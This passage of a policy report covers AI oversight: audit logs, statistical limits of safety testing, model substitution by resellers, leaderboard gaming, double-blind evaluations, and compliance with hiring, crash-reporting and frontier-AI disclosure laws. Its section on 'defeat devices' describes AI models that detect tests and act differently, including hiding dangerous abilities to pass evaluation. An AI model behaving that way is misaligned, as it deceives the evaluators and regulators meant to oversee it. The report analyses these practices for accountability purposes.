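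Sealed storage is a better compromise for high-risk uses. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a design that encrypts log contents and can reveal one event without opening the rest. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, the operator can make old contents permanently unreadable while the hash chain still passes its check. An investigator could then prove that the system had allowed or refused an action but not read the erased details, so encryption still leaves a choice between deleting personal data and keeping evidence.

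Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets, which is a good reason to limit publication but a much weaker reason to keep no records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that this worry can lead to under-reporting, and it distinguishes the evidence a company keeps from the smaller part it discloses. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions on request. For compute accounting, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts that add up to a data centre's total capacity without revealing the details of each job.

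Storage costs look manageable. If a service handled a million sessions a day, each with a one-megabyte log, six months of logs would take up about 180 terabytes. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost $3,600 a month. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the independent record took up 1.08 to 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, depending on the storage method, so adding one would raise the monthly bill to between about $7,500 and $14,000. Reading millions of records would probably cost more than storing them, and companies would need software to search them.

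Logging only a sample of sessions reduces the cost and the amount of personal data stored. If a company keeps a random 10% of sessions, a fault that affects 50 sessions has a 99.5% chance of appearing in at least one saved log, but a single harmful session has a 90% chance of being missing. Sampling can therefore help a regulator study common faults, but it is a poor way to investigate a rare break-in. Driouich and colleagues count sampling-only logs as a compliance gap.

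A large store of conversations would also attract thieves, and longer retention would give them more to steal. Access on demand limits this danger because the logs stay with the companies and officials copy only what a case requires, so there is no central government archive to steal from. But the company keeps control of evidence that may be used against it. Filing hashes of the logs with the authority in advance would reduce this problem because officials could use them to detect later changes, and the hashes would be of little use to a thief.

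## Experiments on testing: what a passed test shows

Logs record what an AI system has already done, while regulators use evaluations to predict what it will do. Even when everyone is honest, a perfect score rules out fewer problems than it seems to.

### How much a clean result rules out

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%. A model used 10 million times a day could therefore pass all 3,000 tests and still fail about 10,000 times a day.

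The evaluator would need about 30 million clean tests to show with the same confidence that this model fails no more than once a day. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from 0.1% to about 0.16%, so a rule that passes models with no failures and rejects those with one may treat equally safe models differently. Existing rules use samples much smaller than 3,000. For example, a Chinese chatbot that refused all 300 test questions it should refuse could still answer 1% of such questions in use.

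The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, the 3,000 results may count for little more than 100 independent ones, which gives a limit of about 3%. Attackers also keep trying requests until one works and then reuse it, so their requests aren't a random sample.

The problem is worse for agents because they act in many steps. An agent with a 0.1% chance of making a harmful error at each step has about a 9.5% chance of making at least one in a 100-step task, if the errors are independent. El Filali and Bedar argue that a single correct output from an agent proves nothing, and that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is good.

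### Whether the tested model is the one in service

A test result doesn't show whether customers are safe if they get a different model from the one tested. Most of the evidence on this practice concerns companies that host or resell other developers' models. These companies can save money by switching to a cheaper model without telling customers.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The researchers checked eight models at each of three resellers by sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases the answers matched the wrong model, and in three more they matched the right one but differed from it substantially. The researchers then tried the method on six services they had built, three honest and three dishonest. It missed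 5% of substitutions and raised false alarms in 3% of honest cases. A statistical comparison of two sets of answers missed about 19% of substitutions.

A service can also pass an identity check and still behave differently from the original. The check identified the right model at all three resellers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet under one type of attack, the official service had a harmfulness score of 0.90 and the resellers about 0.67, so an evaluator who tested through a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. They also warn that a service may change its model after passing.

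Subtler substitutions are harder to find. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to tell text written by four models from text written by their compressed versions, which are cheaper to run. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When a provider used a substitute for only 20% of requests, a statistical test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

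The company TokenRhythm Technologies reports better results in *API-TAIL* (2026). Its method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for harmless differences in settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that still look odd. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 test cases, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that substituted 10% of answers, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same differences in settings, never detected substitution at that rate. The new method failed completely in one test case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size.

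An auditor with deeper access has better options:

| Access | What the auditor can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | Whether the answers fit the advertised model | Compressed or closely related models can escape notice |
| Probabilities the model gave to each word | Whether they match those from a trusted copy | The auditor needs a trusted copy, and the provider can withhold the probabilities |
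| Secure hardware that certifies what is running | Which model and software produced the answers | The provider must install it, and the auditor must trust the chip maker |

Cai and colleagues found that secure hardware cut a busy service's word output by less than 3%, but made users wait about 16% longer for the first word. They concluded that no software method reliably catches a determined provider. *API-TAIL* improves detection, but it requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most frontier models. A regulator with access powers like the EU's could ask the developer for a copy.

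These studies show that outsiders can sometimes detect when one model has been substituted for another, but none examined whether a frontier developer had given a government tester a different model from the one it sold. The substitution rates they found among resellers are not estimates of how often developers do this.

### The best of 27 attempts

A developer can also get a misleading score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models, and found that some developers had tested many versions in private and could choose which one to make public. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its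 Llama 4 release, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. The paper's conference version adds that one developer tested 27 versions before making one public, which ranked second.

The highest score reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and their scores differ only because of random error in the votes. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, the margins of error were roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical models would therefore score about 22 points too high on average.

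In that experiment, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the scores of the identical models were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this kind of random variation. Arena's stronger argument was about the size of the effect. It said that the claimed boost of 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues also describe their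 simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Arena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test as many versions as its system can handle. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently and limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Some of them had an interest in the outcome because they work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

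Fresh votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, but the public still can't see how many versions did badly. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, criticised the company's first response for ignoring this, because developers who can hide their other scores have an incentive to game the system.

The same thing could happen with a safety test. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each of which gives a dangerous answer to 5% of requests, and tests each one on 100 questions. There is a 64% chance that at least one version gives at most one dangerous answer. The developer could report that result truthfully, though that version would be no safer than the others. The US state laws require large developers to summarise their assessments but not to state how many versions they tested. A regulator could correct for most of the effect of luck by retesting the chosen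 version on new questions, and could require developers to disclose every version they tested.

### Defeat devices in AI

The term "defeat device" became widely known in 2015 through Volkswagen's diesel cars. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to any AI system that meets three conditions:

- Some feature of the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use.
- The system behaves differently depending on that feature, and nobody has disclosed this.
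- The system does better on the test's stated measure than it does in use.

A model that hides a dangerous ability during a test counts as evasion, because a low score gets it approved. This doesn't include a filter that openly refuses dangerous requests, since it hides nothing and still refuses them in use, or a model that scores lower only because the questions are unfamiliar.

One of Ferrara's examples also comes from Chatbot Arena. In April 2025 Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental", which briefly ranked second but was a different version from the Llama-4 Maverick that Meta released to the public. The leaderboard's operator said that Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as expected. The operator also published more than 2,000 of the contests and revised the policy. The comparison with a defeat device is debatable, because the word "Experimental" in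 the name hinted at the difference.

Ferrara distinguishes devices that someone installed from those that arose unintentionally in training. Ferrara classifies 19 of 30 published cases as unintended, but does not claim that the sample is complete. Critics of the main experiments point out that the behaviour depends heavily on how researchers word the instructions, so the experiments may have helped to cause it.

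*EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models can tell tests from real use far better than chance, and Ferrara describes cases in which models behave differently in tests. It is less clear how much this distorts safety results. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots and checked their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs with such signs and 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often in runs with such signs, but *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on the models' behavior. Perhaps the models were more suspicious of obviously dangerous tasks, which they would have refused anyway.

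If a model recognises that it is being tested, an evaluator may decide that the result proves too little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment for this reason. A law on compulsory testing should specify what happens when an evaluator gives no verdict. Under a licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act, a missing verdict could prevent the model's release, while California's law would let the developer go ahead.

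The origin of a device also matters legally, because the Commission can fine a model provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. A company that installed a device would have little defence, but if the device arose in training, the Commission would probably have to show that a careful company would have found it. Ferrara wants liability to cover unintended devices too, but leaves the legal details for later work.

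After the Volkswagen case, regulators began measuring emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory and comparing the results. Ferrara proposes the same approach for AI, along with a way to look for the cause of any difference. Working through an ordinary public interface, evaluators would keep the task the same, change other features of the test one at a time, and see whether any of them had an unusually large effect on the model's behaviour. Nobody has yet validated the method in experiments, and it would miss a defeat device that responded to a feature the evaluators had not thought to change.

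### Unannounced tests

An authority could open ordinary customer accounts and test a model without telling the developer. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with the resellers, whom they did not contact during the study because this could have changed how the services behaved. Their results show that unannounced checks can find substitution. They did not repeat the checks with a warning, so the results do not show how much the surprise helped. No published experiment appears to compare announced and unannounced tests of a frontier developer.

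Testing through customer accounts cannot reach a model that a company uses only internally. It also gives the authority only the model's answers. The EU can formally demand deeper access, but the demand has to state a deadline, which gives the company notice. The authority could combine the two methods by running a formal evaluation first and later repeating some of the questions through customer accounts. A large difference in the answers would justify asking whether customers were getting the model that officials had tested.

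### Samples from real use

Evaluators can avoid unrealistic tests by examining a random sample of logged sessions. If 3,000 such sessions contain no failures, the 0.1% limit applies to actual use of the system in that period. This works only if the logs are complete and reviewers can recognise failures in them.

A sample of real requests also makes Ferrara's comparison possible. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in testing but only 90% of those in the sample. The model may be behaving better under test, or the real requests may be harder to recognise as dangerous. Evaluators could check by giving the same model the real requests under test conditions. If it then refused 99% of them, their difficulty could not explain the gap.

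Ferrara reports that developers already compare tests with real use informally, but that these comparisons are not a standard requirement before release. No regulator appears to have published a trial of such a comparison. Besides the privacy problems of any log, the main drawback is that there is nothing to sample until people use the system. Before a public launch, a regulator would have to rely on internal use or a limited release.

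### Evaluators who choose the tests

The evidence for letting evaluators choose their own questions is stronger, though indirect. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on similar questions. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that this test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't apply to its leaderboard. But developers and evaluators often use both elsewhere, and a safety test built that way could have the same weakness.

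Test questions also leak into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked questions for about half of 31 models. An evaluator that writes new questions and keeps them secret reduces this risk. But secret questions can still be poor, as Dave and colleagues' simulation showed, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract may choose easy ones.

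### Blinded tests

Test questions are hard to keep secret from a developer that runs the model itself, because every question passes through its computers. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids this problem. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software connecting the parties, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the research institute AVERI used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

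The tests took place in a secure enclave, a protected environment that encrypts everything it holds in memory. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a hash of all the software running in the enclave. Both sides check that the hash matches software they trust. They then send in the encrypted model and questions, the enclave runs the tests, and the evaluator receives overall scores. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing needed at less than 5%. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only the old model GPT-2 and five questions, all of them public.

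Evaluators still have to trust someone. Trask and colleagues argue that, if the software is sound, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to see the data or fake the results. In the pilot, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud service, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers' independence. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would protect a regulator better. The system would also fail if the chip's secret key leaked or the software had a serious flaw.

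The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test with material that both want to protect. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no estimate of how much gaming such a test would prevent. The signed hash could help detect substitution, but only if the developer's public service also ran in an enclave and provided a signed hash. Blinding does not stop the model from recognising a test. It may make recognition easier for agents, because the enclave has to restrict outside connections to keep the questions secret, and an agent that normally browses the web would have to use a simulated one.

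## Measured compliance with disclosure laws already in force

Few AI laws are old enough for anyone to have counted how many companies obey them. The best evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software, in force since July 2023, and a 2021 federal order on crashes involving automated driving. California's SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and most of what developers send the state is confidential.

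### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to help decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

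For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Some of the 95% of employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring applicants. One bases its decisions 40% on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a written test. The other weights all three equally. Only the first has to publish an audit, and a job seeker can't see the weights. The law also provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool isn't covered.

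The true compliance rate is therefore unknown. If half of the 391 employers used a covered tool, about 195 should have published an audit and only 9% of those did. If the 18 employers that published audits were the only ones using a covered tool, compliance was 100%. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The employer may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have a finished audit that it decided not to publish because of the legal risk.

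Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so an employer with a bad ratio may save money by not disclosing it or by never commissioning the audit.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that 96% of the impact ratios in the reports from the student study were above 0.8. This may mean that the tools were mostly fair by that measure, or that employers with worse results kept them private.

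In a larger count, Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. Some companies had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had properly saved it. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The gap probably overstates evasion, since much of that software may fall outside the city's narrow definition.

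A published audit can also be poor evidence. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that counting them could often push a tool's ratio below 0.8. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.9. Another 60 applicants don't state their sex, and 15 of them advance. If all 60 are women, the women's rate falls to 37.5% and the ratio to 0.75. An employer that published the 0.9 would count as compliant in either study.

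### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the AI hiring law in the law's first two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Even if only half of the 17 were violations, the department missed most of them. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help in deciding whether companies had complied.

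DLA Piper describes the 32 cases as reviews of audits that companies had published. If so, the sample left out employers that published nothing, and the department could not have found violations by them.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) reports that for those employers the department relied on complaints and received very few. One reason was that 311, the city's general helpline, misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls, which never reached the department. Applicants also have little reason to complain if nobody has told them that software scored them. The low number of complaints is therefore not evidence that employers were obeying the law.

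A detection rate this low removes most of a fine's deterrent effect. If the city finds one problem in 17, the expected fine for a year-long violation falls from $547,500 to about $32,000, even assuming the city examines every employer.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, have companies demonstrate their tools. It also has more resources. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. This autumn the department warned companies against using algorithms in ways that harm workers or consumers. But its largest recent case, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash in September, concerned delivery workers' pay,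 so it is weak evidence that the department now catches more violations of Local Law 144. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools affect employees, which could provide better evidence.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. It relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman said the annual list published in March contained a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully, or that they are using more AI.

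Connecticut drew on the New York law for its own, which takes effect in October 2027. The Connecticut law covers a tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, so an employer could not avoid it just by giving an interview the same weight as a score. Researchers will therefore find it easier than in New York to argue that a tool is covered. But Connecticut requires only notices to applicants and employees, not an audit, so researchers will find it harder to learn whether a tool is fair.

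### Crash reports for automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, avoids the problem of employers' discretion by naming the companies that must report, so they cannot decide that its order doesn't apply to them. It served 108 companies with its first standing order on crash reports in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

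The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance that can steer and control speed together while a human supervises. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and someone died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, or the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing. Companies must report many less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly, but do not have to report those of cars with driver assistance.

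NHTSA has amended the order three times:

| Version | In force | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | June 2021 | Named companies must report crashes, the most serious within one day |
| First amendment | August 2021 | New web form; no change to what companies report |
| Second amendment | May 2023 | Five-day deadline for some less serious crashes; clearer definitions of when a system is on and when a company has notice |
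| Third amendment | June 2025 | Five days for the most serious crashes too; fewer minor crashes; no monthly report when there is nothing to report |

*NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explains that the second amendment responded to industry concerns and wrote down some practices that NHTSA already required. The third amendment reduced the reporting work more substantially. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often did not begin for several days. It adds that most companies contact the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. However, a reporting duty matters most for the companies that would not do so.

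Until June 2025, companies had to file a report every month even if they had no crashes, so a missing report was a visible violation of the order. Now a month without a report may mean that the company had no crashes or that it failed to report them. A missing audit in New York is similarly ambiguous. NHTSA considered 14 public comments on the order in 2026, including proposals to change the definitions of "notice" and "crash", and left the order unchanged.

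### Late, missing and wrong crash reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted several reports "several months or more" after the crashes, according to Claims Journal (2025). At the time, reports were due one or five days after the company had notice of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed.

NHTSA's letter to Tesla that October, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists 123 reports that may have been late. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash, not the day it happens, so Tesla might have reported on time even if a car failed to send its data for four months. NHTSA therefore asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash, how its staff search for reportable crashes, and when its systems had failed since August 2021.

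This defence is harder to use under the order than under California's SB 53, where the deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident. NHTSA counts information from any source as notice, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it.

The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. If all 123 reports were violations and NHTSA treated them as one series, each day of delay would add about $3.4 million until Tesla reached the cap after 41 days, and further delay would not increase the fine.

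The agency could find late reports by comparing two dates on each form, but this method cannot detect reports that were never sent. In the same letter, NHTSA cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked Tesla why it had not reported the crash. A fatal crash usually leaves police records and press coverage, while a minor one may leave almost no record outside the company. Police records would help estimate how many crashes go unreported, but officers often can't tell whether driver assistance was on. The best evidence is the car's data, which the manufacturer may control.

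Reports that arrive on time may still be wrong. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified driver assistance as self-driving or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the data. Anyone who used the original figures to compare the safety of the two technologies could have reached the wrong conclusion. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the system's version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders therefore often lack the details they need to spot a misleading report.

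Omissions are even harder to find. The robotaxi company Cruise reported a 2023 crash without mentioning that its car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year and estimates that most take about 15 minutes to review. In that time a reviewer can notice an empty field, but probably can't discover that a plausible account leaves something out.

### SB 53 in its first year

Outsiders can quite easily check compliance with SB 53's publication requirements by looking for a large developer's safety framework on its website and for a transparency report when it releases a model. Anthropic, for instance, published its framework in December 2025, before the law took effect. But counting frameworks would reveal little about their quality because, as a California Assembly analysis noted, the bill sets no particular standards for them.

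The first widely reported allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and it did not think this model could. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied.

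The dispute shows why publication is useful, since the Midas Project could find the mismatch only because both OpenAI's promises and its report on the model were public. But OpenAI had written the rule, so it could defend itself by explaining what its own ambiguous sentence meant. Comparing the two documents also could not have revealed a false test result.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, predicted this dependence on outsiders in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It expected enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

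Much less is public about what the state has received, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until January. In February 2026 the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, but the same article lists "discover" among the terms that the law leaves undefined and companies should define for themselves. Two developers that learn of the same kind of incident on the same day could therefore start counting the 15 days from different dates.

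Even a complete official count will be hard to interpret. If the state reports no incidents, it may be because none met the narrow definition, or because developers missed or concealed some. Since the state will combine and anonymise the figures, outsiders who know of a particular incident will probably be unable to check whether it was counted.

Calculating a compliance rate also requires knowing how many companies the law covers. Suppose six large developers publish frameworks. The compliance rate is 100% if they are the only companies that have crossed the law's thresholds for computing and revenue, but only two-thirds if three others have crossed both without saying so. Revenue is often public, but developers frequently keep the amount of computing they use secret. New York's register will help count the companies that sign up, but unlike NHTSA's list, it depends on companies coming forward,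 so it will not show which covered firms failed to register.

After most of a year, Ziosi and co-authors still treat some of these questions as open, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. The report also says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI, all of which have a direct interest in the answers.

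Failure to publish a required document is likely to remain the easiest breach to pursue, and the EU's AI Office has already questioned firms that published no summary of their training data. Officials would have to check a sample of reports against the companies' own records to find false or incomplete ones, much as the Comptroller's auditors rechecked the 32 companies in New York. SB 53 does not give California routine access to company records.

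## Companies that misled regulators: Volkswagen, Uber and Cruise

Enforcement of AI laws has barely begun, so the best-documented cases of companies deceiving a regulator about their technology come from transport. Volkswagen sold diesel cars rigged to pass emissions tests, Uber kept city inspectors off its ride-hailing service, and the robotaxi company Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its reports. Court and agency documents show what each company hid and how officials found out.

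### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A carmaker must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that a model meets federal emissions limits before selling it in the United States. California also has its own regulator, the California Air Resources Board. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began work on a diesel engine that had to meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the limits with an engine that enough Americans would want to buy. So they used software that recognised the laboratory test and weakened the pollution controls the rest of the time. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

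Volkswagen had a chance to stop in July 2012, when engineers investigating hardware failures explained the software to two senior managers. Prosecutors allege that both managers encouraged the engineers to keep hiding it. In 2014 Volkswagen refined the deception through a software update, which it told regulators was meant to improve durability and emissions.

Researchers with no official powers exposed the cars. In March 2014, a West Virginia University team published road measurements, commissioned by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, showing that some Volkswagen cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The California board, working with the EPA, then tested cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen staff answered with data and presentations that falsely blamed innocent technical faults.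 The company admitted using the software in September 2015, only after the agencies had made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. Without certification, it could not sell those models.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice, and importing cars using false statements, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. The obstruction charge was brought because employees had destroyed documents. The company paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Two earlier settlements, for $14.7 billion and $1 billion, dealt mainly with the cars on the road and the pollution they had caused.

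The total of $20 billion was about $34,000 per car, more than many of the cars had cost new. It was about 8% of the Volkswagen group's 2016 revenue of €217 billion. Most of it was the cost of putting right the damage. The criminal and civil penalties alone were just under 2% of revenue, less than the up to 3% that the EU can now fine a provider of general-purpose AI models.

A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees. The FBI had arrested one of them, Oliver Schmidt, in Miami. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to seven years in prison. Volkswagen received three years of probation and an independent monitor. It also had to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed its cheating.

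### Uber and Portland's inspectors

In December 2014 Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without the required city permits. Enforcement officers tried to gather evidence by ordering rides through the app. On 5 December one of them booked four rides at a concert hall within half an hour, and the driver cancelled every time.

Uber was using a software tool called Greyball to deny rides to accounts it had linked to officials. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that the company had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and had refused 29 ride requests in two weeks. The city described the four cancelled rides in a sworn statement when it sued Uber that month. Officials therefore had evidence of a problem almost immediately, but they didn't learn the cause for more than two years.

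The authorities learned about Greyball in March 2017, when The New York Times reported that Uber had used it against them in several countries. Four current and former employees had described the program to the paper and supplied documents, according to the Times passage that Gruber (2017) quotes. Within a week, Uber said it would stop using the tool against officials (Fortune, 2017).

Portland then demanded an explanation. Uber's first reply was incomplete, so the city wrote again, and on 21 April the company's lawyers admitted what it had done in December 2014. The bureau also checked whether the practice had continued. Since April 2015 its officers had inspected some drivers by ordering rides through the app and others by walking up to cars waiting at the airport. Uber could have sent its best drivers to officers who used the app, but it could not choose which drivers they inspected at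 the airport. The two groups failed inspections at similar rates and for similar reasons, and customer complaints showed nothing suspicious. The bureau found no evidence of evasion after April 2015, but warned that this did not prove there had been none.

Portland closed its investigation in September 2017 without penalising Uber. Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017) reports that the company complied with a subpoena and that officials found no sign it was still using Greyball. Federal prosecutors also opened an inquiry, but it does not appear to have led to charges.

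Greyball was one of several reasons London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017. The authority also said that Uber had given it and the High Court misleading information about how the company took bookings. In June 2018 a court granted Uber a 15-month licence with strict monitoring, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018). ITS International's *Uber granted 15-month trial to operate in London* (2018) reports that Uber had to pay the authority's legal costs of £425,000. That was about 40 minutes of revenue for the company, which took in about $7.9 billion in 2017.

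All the refused rides came before Portland explicitly banned companies from blocking officials, which it did in April 2015 when it first gave Uber a permit. After the investigation, the Portland Bureau of Transportation recommended clearer rules that would punish any attempt to deceive officials with a fine or the suspension or loss of a permit. It also wanted more inspectors and live data from the companies.

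### Cruise's crash reports

Three agencies regulated Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned. NHTSA's order at the time required a first report of a serious crash within a day and an update after ten days, covering what happened before, during and after the impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the permits for driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission regulated the passenger service and required copies of the crash reports Cruise sent to the DMV.

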